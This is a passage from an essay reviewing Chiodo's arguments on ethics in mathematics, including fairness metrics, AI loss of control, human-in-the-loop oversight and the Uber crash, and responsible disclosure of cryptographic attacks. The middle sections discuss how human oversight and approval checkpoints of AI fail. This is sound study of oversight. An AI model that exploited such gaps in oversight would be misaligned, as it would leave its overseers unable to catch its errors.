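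In both groups the program catches 80% of those who reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend, so it seems fair by these two measures. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in group A who do not reoffend (20%) and only 4 of the 80 in group B (5%). Someone in group A who does not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged. The designers could equalise the false alarm rates only by giving up one of the other two equalities, unless both groups reoffended at the same rate or the program were perfect.

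ProPublica and the makers of COMPAS were largely arguing about which of these comparisons matters, a question they can't settle with more mathematics. Chiodo imagines a company telling a judge that it has proved its hiring program fair under a peer-reviewed definition. The proof may be correct, but a rejected applicant would find it very hard to challenge the company's choice of definition.

Programs can also cause harm when each does what its designer intended. In 2011 two sellers on Amazon let software set the price of a biology book. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the rival's, and the other at 1.270589 times. Each round therefore raised the price by about 27%, and fewer than sixty rounds would take it from $35 to $23 million, roughly where it ended up. Neither seller had allowed for the other's program. The result was funny because nobody had to buy the book, but Chiodo asks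 what would happen if two self-driving cars from different makers misjudged each other in the same way.

Chiodo's careers-day warning was about who gets the tools that mathematicians make. He extends it to the developers of very powerful AI, even if they do nothing harmful with it themselves.

### Losing control to ordinary AI

Chiodo's recent work on AI asks what people stand to lose. Many writers use "loss of control" to mean that humans can no longer restrain a very capable AI system. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control instead as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. This requires four things:

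- People must be able to set goals and change them.
- They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The goals of the parts, such as a company's departments, must fit those of the whole.

AI far below superintelligence can damage any of these. A court flooded with fake evidence, which is easy to generate but hard to check, may lose the ability to settle cases. Chin and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people practised fractions with an AI assistant and then unexpectedly lost access to it. They solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant.

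The claim that ordinary AI can cause loss of control results partly from the wide definition, under which a truck driver who has a heart attack also loses control. The claim is therefore little evidence of how likely an AI takeover is. But the definition is useful in practice because it directs attention to what a court or a hospital has to keep doing. The work draws on management theory and on cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation. None of it depends on the argument about neutrality, so someone who thinks that theorems have no moral character could accept every recommendation in it.

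For safety-critical decisions, Chin and colleagues advise organisations to first limit where, when and how they use AI, because in some settings the risks are too great. Organisations that do use it need a human overseer who knows the field, has training and support, and understands how such oversight fails. Elsewhere, Chin and colleagues recommend giving AI more responsibility in small, reversible steps. They would let it set routine goals, which people can check quickly, but only advise on strategy.

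The advice on overseers draws on a classification that uses computability theory, Chiodo's original field. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) treat the human as an "oracle", an outside source that a computation can consult. They distinguish three arrangements, illustrated here with a route planner. In trivial monitoring, the planner offers the driver one route to accept or reject. In endpoint action, it offers several and the driver picks one. In involved interaction, driver and planner work out the journey together, with each answer affecting the next question. They favour involved interaction where feasible, although it makes a failure harder to trace to one decision.

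Chiodo and colleagues' main example of trivial monitoring is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It had no category for someone crossing the road away from a crossing, though the designers could certainly have known that people do this. It therefore spent 4.1 seconds classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". It first predicted a collision with 1.5 seconds left, and warned the operator with 0.2 seconds left, about as long as a person takes to react. The operator had been looking down, allegedly at her phone, and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact. She was inattentive, but they argue that the arrangement was also bad, because the company expected her to stay alert for long stretches with nothing to do.

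Human approval at the end of a process does not guarantee that failures are caught either. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), an analysis of 695 documented incidents, includes failures that an approval checkpoint would miss. Chin and colleagues describe how Starbucks in South Korea launched a "Tank Day" promotion on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan allegedly written by an AI tool. Seven people took part in the four-stage approval process, and some signed off without opening the attachments.

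### How much of the harm was the mathematics?

The cases prove that mathematical work can cause harm. For example, if the Uber software had recognised the pedestrian at once, the car would have had over five seconds to brake. But the cases don't show how much of the harm the mathematics caused in the larger disasters, because to work that out we would need to know what people would have done without it.

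Chiodo distinguishes between models that improve a decision people have to make anyway, such as how to divide a hospital's budget among wards, and models that lead people to try something new, such as selling tranches of mortgages. The second kind is more plausibly a cause of what follows. But cheap credit, rising house prices and ratings agencies that took fees from the sellers also encouraged the mortgage boom. Chiodo and Clifton acknowledge that the causes of the crisis were complex, and they don't say how much of the $700 billion a better formula would have saved.

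## Who is responsible, and what sceptics say

A mathematician can share responsibility for a harm without having caused most of it. Chiodo illustrates this with a 2017 case in which a developer reportedly copied 40,000 pictures from the dating app Tinder to train a program to tell men from women. He then posted them on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, where other people downloaded the collection over 300 times. Chiodo asks his students to list everyone involved, and then to consider separately who might go to jail, who might sue whom and who acted wrongly. The developer is the obvious culprit, but blaming him doesn't clear the others. Tinder had already had trouble with people exploiting the same weakness, Kaggle hosted the pictures, and those who downloaded them could have asked where they came from.

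Many mathematicians accept this in general but give reasons why it doesn't apply to them. Chiodo has replied to several of these.

### "Management will decide"

Chiodo finds it "staggering" how often students tell him that ethical concerns are up to management. Chiodo and Clifton reply that managers only partly understand the work, since it would be pointless for them to redo it all, and may care more about the organisation's aims than about society.

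In the *Primer*, Chiodo considers what kind of manager could do the job. One trained as a historian might foresee the social effects of a program but miss a feedback loop in the code. A former mathematician could follow the code but usually has no more training in ethics than her staff. He then imagines a "magic manager" who is good at both, but even she might have five to ten people under her, and checking someone's mathematics can take longer than doing it. He concludes that mathematicians must at least start the process themselves.

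This shows that managers can't do it alone, but not that mathematicians can do it better. His complaint that the former mathematician knows the model and not the world also applies to her staff. The care-home modellers, for example, needed somebody who knew how agency staff worked. Chiodo's answer is to give mathematicians a little training, enough to make them "5% ethics, 95% mathematics", so that they can then ask others for help. That is more reasonable than Chiodo and Clifton's "No one else can, so we must", since an employer could hire someone just to review the work. But a mathematician who knows that an assumption is false should certainly tell her manager, who may have no other way to find out.

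### "The law will decide"

Chiodo and Clifton point out that the law lags behind technology. The European Union began writing its data protection law, the GDPR, in 2011, and it took effect only in 2018. Lawmakers may also misunderstand the subject. Chiodo and Clifton quote a British MP who suggested using algorithms to check algorithms. This is less foolish than they imply, since software can compare false alarm rates once people have decided which rates matter. Their best point is that plenty of immoral things are legal, so even if the law kept up with technology, not everything it permitted would be acceptable.

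The law has caught up somewhat since they wrote in 2019. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Chiodo tells his students that the Act imposes duties on "providers", who develop AI systems and put them on the market, even if they never use the systems. The largest fines are €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (The Next Web, 2026), the European Commission has also been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

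These are serious powers, but they began two years after the Act came into force, which is a long time in AI. Chiodo presents the Act as making people who write code legally accountable, but the provider is normally a company, so an employee who trains a model doesn't usually pay the fine. The Act gives her employer a reason to listen to her doubts, but it contains no guidance for her if the employer ignores them.

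Individual designers sometimes face lawsuits. Chiodo describes one against two psychologists who designed the CIA's interrogation programme after 2001. They had not directly interrogated the two surviving plaintiffs, but a judge ruled in 2017 that a trial could examine whether they had aided and abetted torture. They settled, and the CIA had agreed in advance to cover such costs. Chiodo stretches the word "algorithms" to cover their methods, but the principle would apply equally to someone who designed software for the same purpose.

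### "If you don't do it, someone else will"

Chiodo and Clifton give two replies to the claim that if you don't do the work, someone else will. The first is that mathematicians are scarce, so an employer may struggle to replace one who refuses. The second is that the claim is logically equivalent to its contrapositive, "If no one else does it, then you will." They call this absurd, since nobody would build a nuclear bomb just because everyone else had declined.

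The logical reply fails because contraposition is unreliable for claims about what would happen. It is safe in mathematics, where "if P then Q" means only that P is never true without Q. But suppose Anna will refuse a job whatever anyone else does, and Ben is ready to take it. Her manager is right that if Anna refuses, Ben will do it. The contrapositive is that if Ben doesn't do it, Anna won't refuse. That is false, because she would still refuse if Ben fell ill. So the absurdity of the contrapositive doesn't refute a claim of this kind.

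Chiodo and Clifton make a stronger point when they say that someone else only *might* do the job. Chiodo adds that a replacement may be slow to find or less skilled, and that delay can be almost as good as prevention. For instance, a flaw that a spy agency wants to exploit may be fixed in the meantime. If there is an 80% chance that someone else will do the job just as harmfully, refusing still removes a fifth of the expected harm. To make refusing easier, he advises mathematicians to save money, join a union and agree with colleagues beforehand on what they won't do.

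His students raise a better objection, that they might do the job less harmfully than the colleague who would replace them. Chiodo accepts that this is sometimes true. He tells them to judge each case separately and to remember that an open refusal may encourage that colleague to refuse too.

But a mathematician could still be responsible for the harm even if refusing would have prevented nothing because someone else was certain to replace her. A getaway driver isn't innocent just because the gang had another driver waiting. Chiodo would do better to make this point, because he disputes only whether the mathematician is replaceable, which leaves the excuse available to anyone who is.

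Chiodo repeats the argument from scarcity in October 2026 without asking whether AI systems, which now solve open problems in mathematics, have weakened it. An employer whose mathematicians refuse may now need only one willing person to direct an AI system. Chiodo also says that a new team would struggle to take over uncommented code, but AI can help explain code. The argument is therefore weaker than it was in 2019, at least for work that AI does well.

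People still decide what to use these systems for. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), by Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, holds human authors solely responsible for the correctness of results they publish with AI's help. It also asks mathematicians to evaluate the ethical consequences of their research and, if necessary, withdraw from harmful work. Chiodo did not help write it, so he is no longer unusual in asking this of mathematicians.

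### "I only publish theorems"

Chiodo and Clifton ask what a number theorist should do if she discovers a fast way to factor large numbers. Many mathematicians tell them they would post it online immediately because they have a right to publish their work. When Chiodo and Clifton mentioned the damage to RSA, a widely used encryption system, one replied, "Well, it's their fault for using RSA."

RSA works because multiplying two primes is easy but recovering them from the product is hard. Suppose Alice's primes are 5 and 11. She publishes their product, 55, and the exponent 3. To send her the number 2, Bob computes 2³ = 8. Alice recovers the 2 by raising 8 to the power 27 and taking the remainder on division by 55. She chose 27 because 3 × 27 = 81 leaves remainder 1 on division by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40. Anyone who can factor 55 can find the 27 too. Real keys use products hundreds of digits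 long, which no publicly known method can factor in a reasonable time. Chiodo and Clifton expect that internet commerce would collapse if someone suddenly published a fast method.

A defender of neutrality can agree that publishing the algorithm at once would be wrong, because that is a judgment about what its author does, and the algorithm is equally correct unpublished. Diffie's problem, that nobody may conceive of an application for 150 years, doesn't arise here because she knows immediately what her algorithm would break. So a pure mathematician can be responsible for foreseeable harm. But Chiodo and Clifton also ask whether any mathematics is safe from ethical considerations if number theory isn't, and one example can't settle that. Factoring has been important to security since the 1970s, whereas someone who writes a typical paper on infinite groups has nobody to warn.

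Security researchers often report a flaw to the people responsible for the system before they tell the public. Anthropic, an AI company, did this in 2026 when it found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. It told HAWK's designers in June, shared advance copies of its research with the US government and industry partners, and posted the attack to a public mailing list when it released its results.

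In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with cryptographers, had found more efficient ways to forge RSA signatures and factor RSA keys (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). The attacks affected older 1024-bit keys. Keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure, so anyone affected could already switch to longer keys. Chiodo and Clifton's number theorist would have a harder choice because, if her method were fast enough, longer keys wouldn't help and people would have to replace RSA altogether.

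Secrecy has drawbacks too. Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, describes how speculation in late November that an AI company had broken 2048-bit RSA led Germany's cybersecurity agency to investigate. Stone (2026), in *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?*, found no public evidence of a break. He reports that US agencies revealed in a statement on 2 December that AI companies had made discoveries about cryptography already in use. The agencies didn't name the algorithm and saw no urgent danger to most users.

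One of those agencies, the NSA, had kept the Windows flaw behind WannaCry secret for over five years, so a number theorist might reasonably hesitate to tell it first. Chiodo and Clifton acknowledge that disclosure is complicated and don't say what she should do, but they show that "It's my right to publish" is a poor answer.

### Kossak's mathematicians

Kossak, who puts himself at level 0 because he thinks general ethics is enough, doubts that mathematicians need any of this explained to them. He may be right about principles, since the rule against exposing people to risks they haven't agreed to applies across professions. But a banker could apply that rule to mortgage tranches only if she knew that her model understated the risk of defaults happening together. Doctors similarly study medical ethics even though general ethics already applies to them.

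Kossak also calls the portrait of mathematicians in Chiodo and Bursill-Hall's 2018 paper "cartoonish and false". Chiodo and Bursill-Hall describe people who avoid publicity, may be vicious in email arguments, and dislike committees and political debate. Kossak studied at the University of Warsaw in the 1970s and remembers nobody like that among his professors. The mathematics department was a centre of opposition to the communist government, and the secret police planted informants there posing as students.

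Janusz Onyszkiewicz, who taught him model theory, helped found the Solidarity trade union's Warsaw-area branch, was interned for a year under martial law, and later served twice as Poland's defence minister. Andrzej Zarach, who taught him set theory, could not get an academic job in Warsaw because of his politics. He moved to Wrocław and founded a Solidarity unit. When all but one student dropped his difficult proof theory course, he kept teaching the one who remained, a well-known police informant.

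These examples are good evidence against the claim about personality but weaker evidence about ethics in mathematics, because someone can risk prison for democracy and never wonder who uses his theorems. Kossak's most relevant example is a 1971 logic conference in Denmark, which mathematicians organised in protest at NATO's funding of another one in Cambridge. They were asking who pays for mathematics and why, as Chiodo wants mathematicians to do. The example counts against his description of the profession but supports his view of what mathematicians should think about.

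Kossak took up the subject after reading what Alexandre Borovik, a retired Manchester mathematician, had written about the Cambridge project. Borovik does not defend neutrality himself, and his *The Tool/Weapon Duality of Mathematics* (2026) offers a manifesto on the moral choices that mathematicians face. Devlin, in a column of the same title, quotes Borovik's statement that mathematics began as "a weapon of subjugation and tyrannic control". Devlin himself did research for the US military. He writes that one project was meant to protect lives but was part of an effort that clearly involved killing people, and that he worked out an ethical position before going ahead. Kossak could cite Devlin as another mathematician who doesn't fit the stereotype.

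### The oil pipe and the coral reef

Chiodo's evidence about mathematicians comes largely from his classroom, and the oil pipe problem is his favourite example. Suppose a rig is 4 km offshore and a refinery is 10 km along a straight coast from the nearest point on land. Pipe costs £5 million per kilometre under water and £3 million on land. If the pipe comes ashore x km along the coast, the cost in millions is

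5√(16 + x²) + 3(10 − x)

This is lowest at x = 3, where the pipe costs £46 million.

Chiodo asks students to plan a pipe but leaves out some of the distances and costs. They nearly always ask for these figures and seldom ask what is in the sea or on the shore. Some race to finish first, although he hasn't mentioned a competition. When he brings up a coral reef and they object that this is no longer a mathematics question, he replies that he never said it was one.

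Chiodo blames his students' training, in which they solve thousands of problems that contain exactly the information they need. This is plausible, but a lecturer in a mathematics faculty who draws a rig and a straight coastline strongly hints that he wants calculus. Engineering students might react the same way, and Chiodo doesn't compare the two groups. On the other hand, his students chose to attend a course on ethics, so they are probably more alert to ethical issues than most.

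The mathematics is also still useful once someone has noticed the reef. If the cheapest route crosses the reef and running the pipe straight ashore would avoid it, saving the reef adds £4 million, bringing the cost to £50 million. Calculus can't determine whether the reef is worth the extra money, but whoever decides will want to know the figure.

Neither Chiodo nor Kossak has surveyed mathematicians. Chiodo relies on how students at one university respond to his exercises, and Kossak on his memories of colleagues he admired, many of them logicians who lived under a dictatorship. Pritchard, who has taught about 170 students in his workshops, hasn't met the widespread resistance that others report. Chiodo may well be right that many mathematics students overlook the reef, but students are only part of the profession.

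Pritchard also warns against a "deficit model", in which mathematicians would behave better if they knew more history or had the right philosophy. He thinks grading their ethical engagement achieves nothing. In his experience, those who resist often believe strongly that mathematics has values of its own, such as truth, and suspect that someone is covertly introducing different ones. Chiodo insists that his levels don't rank people by goodness, but it is hard to tell someone he is at level zero without seeming to judge him. Kossak, for example, cares about ethics and is at level zero only because he rejects a philosophical claim.

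Chiodo does not appear to have published a reply to Kossak. The *Primer* came out the year after Kossak's article. Its account of level 0 does not mention him and repeats the claim that most mathematicians are at that level.

### Courses, checklists and an oath

Kossak thinks people learn to behave ethically from role models, and that no course can teach it. His example is Martin Heidegger, whose philosophical learning didn't stop him from joining the Nazi party. This shows that learning doesn't guarantee good conduct, but Chiodo and Bursill-Hall have a smaller aim. They think most mathematicians don't want to hurt anyone but fail to notice when they might. A course can help them notice, even if it can't improve their character.

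There is some evidence that Chiodo's teaching changes what students say. At the start of the first lecture, students asked what ethics in mathematics means typically give answers such as "Nothing" and "Mathematics can't hurt anyone". About twenty minutes and two exercises later, they suggest "Showing restraint" and consulting the people affected. But by then Chiodo has made his views fairly clear, and the answers don't show what the students will do at work. Some do take the subject further. Yasmine and Siewert describe the 2023–24 course in *Our Experience and Learnings from the Cambridge University Ethics in Mathematics Course*, and both later wrote with Chiodo about human oversight of AI.

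Chiodo and Bursill-Hall think it might work even better to put ethical questions into ordinary problem sheets. One of Chiodo's exercises uses a model of an epidemic in which a drug cuts the mortality rate from 3/5 to 2/5. But the share of the population that survives in the long run falls from 4/5 to 3/5, presumably because sick people live longer and infect more people. Students have to decide whether to release the drug, and whether they would want it for their own child.

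Chiodo complains that most ethical frameworks describe good outcomes without explaining how to reach them, which is like giving someone a differential equation and telling her that the answer is a function that satisfies it. The ten pillars of the *Manifesto* instead give mathematicians questions to ask as they work, such as who will own the result and where the data came from. The questions about feedback loops would have been useful to PredPol's designers. But a checklist's usefulness depends on the people using it, and Pritchard warns that institutions can reduce ethics to compliance, so that anyone who has followed the procedure feels blameless.

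Chiodo calls a Hippocratic Oath for mathematicians "Necessary, but not sufficient". Doctors have patients, licensing bodies and years of training in medical ethics, and their oath is a reminder of all that. Mathematicians have no licence to lose, and their work may affect an employer, its customers and strangers whose interests conflict. An oath for operations research, proposed in 2002, had only 75 signatures by 2009. Chiodo would start with mission statements at universities and companies, followed by compulsory courses, an international code of ethics and professional societies that investigate complaints, with an oath as the natural final step. This order is sensible, but it undermines his claim that an oath is necessary, because it is hard to see why mathematicians who already had the training, the code and the complaints procedure would still need one.
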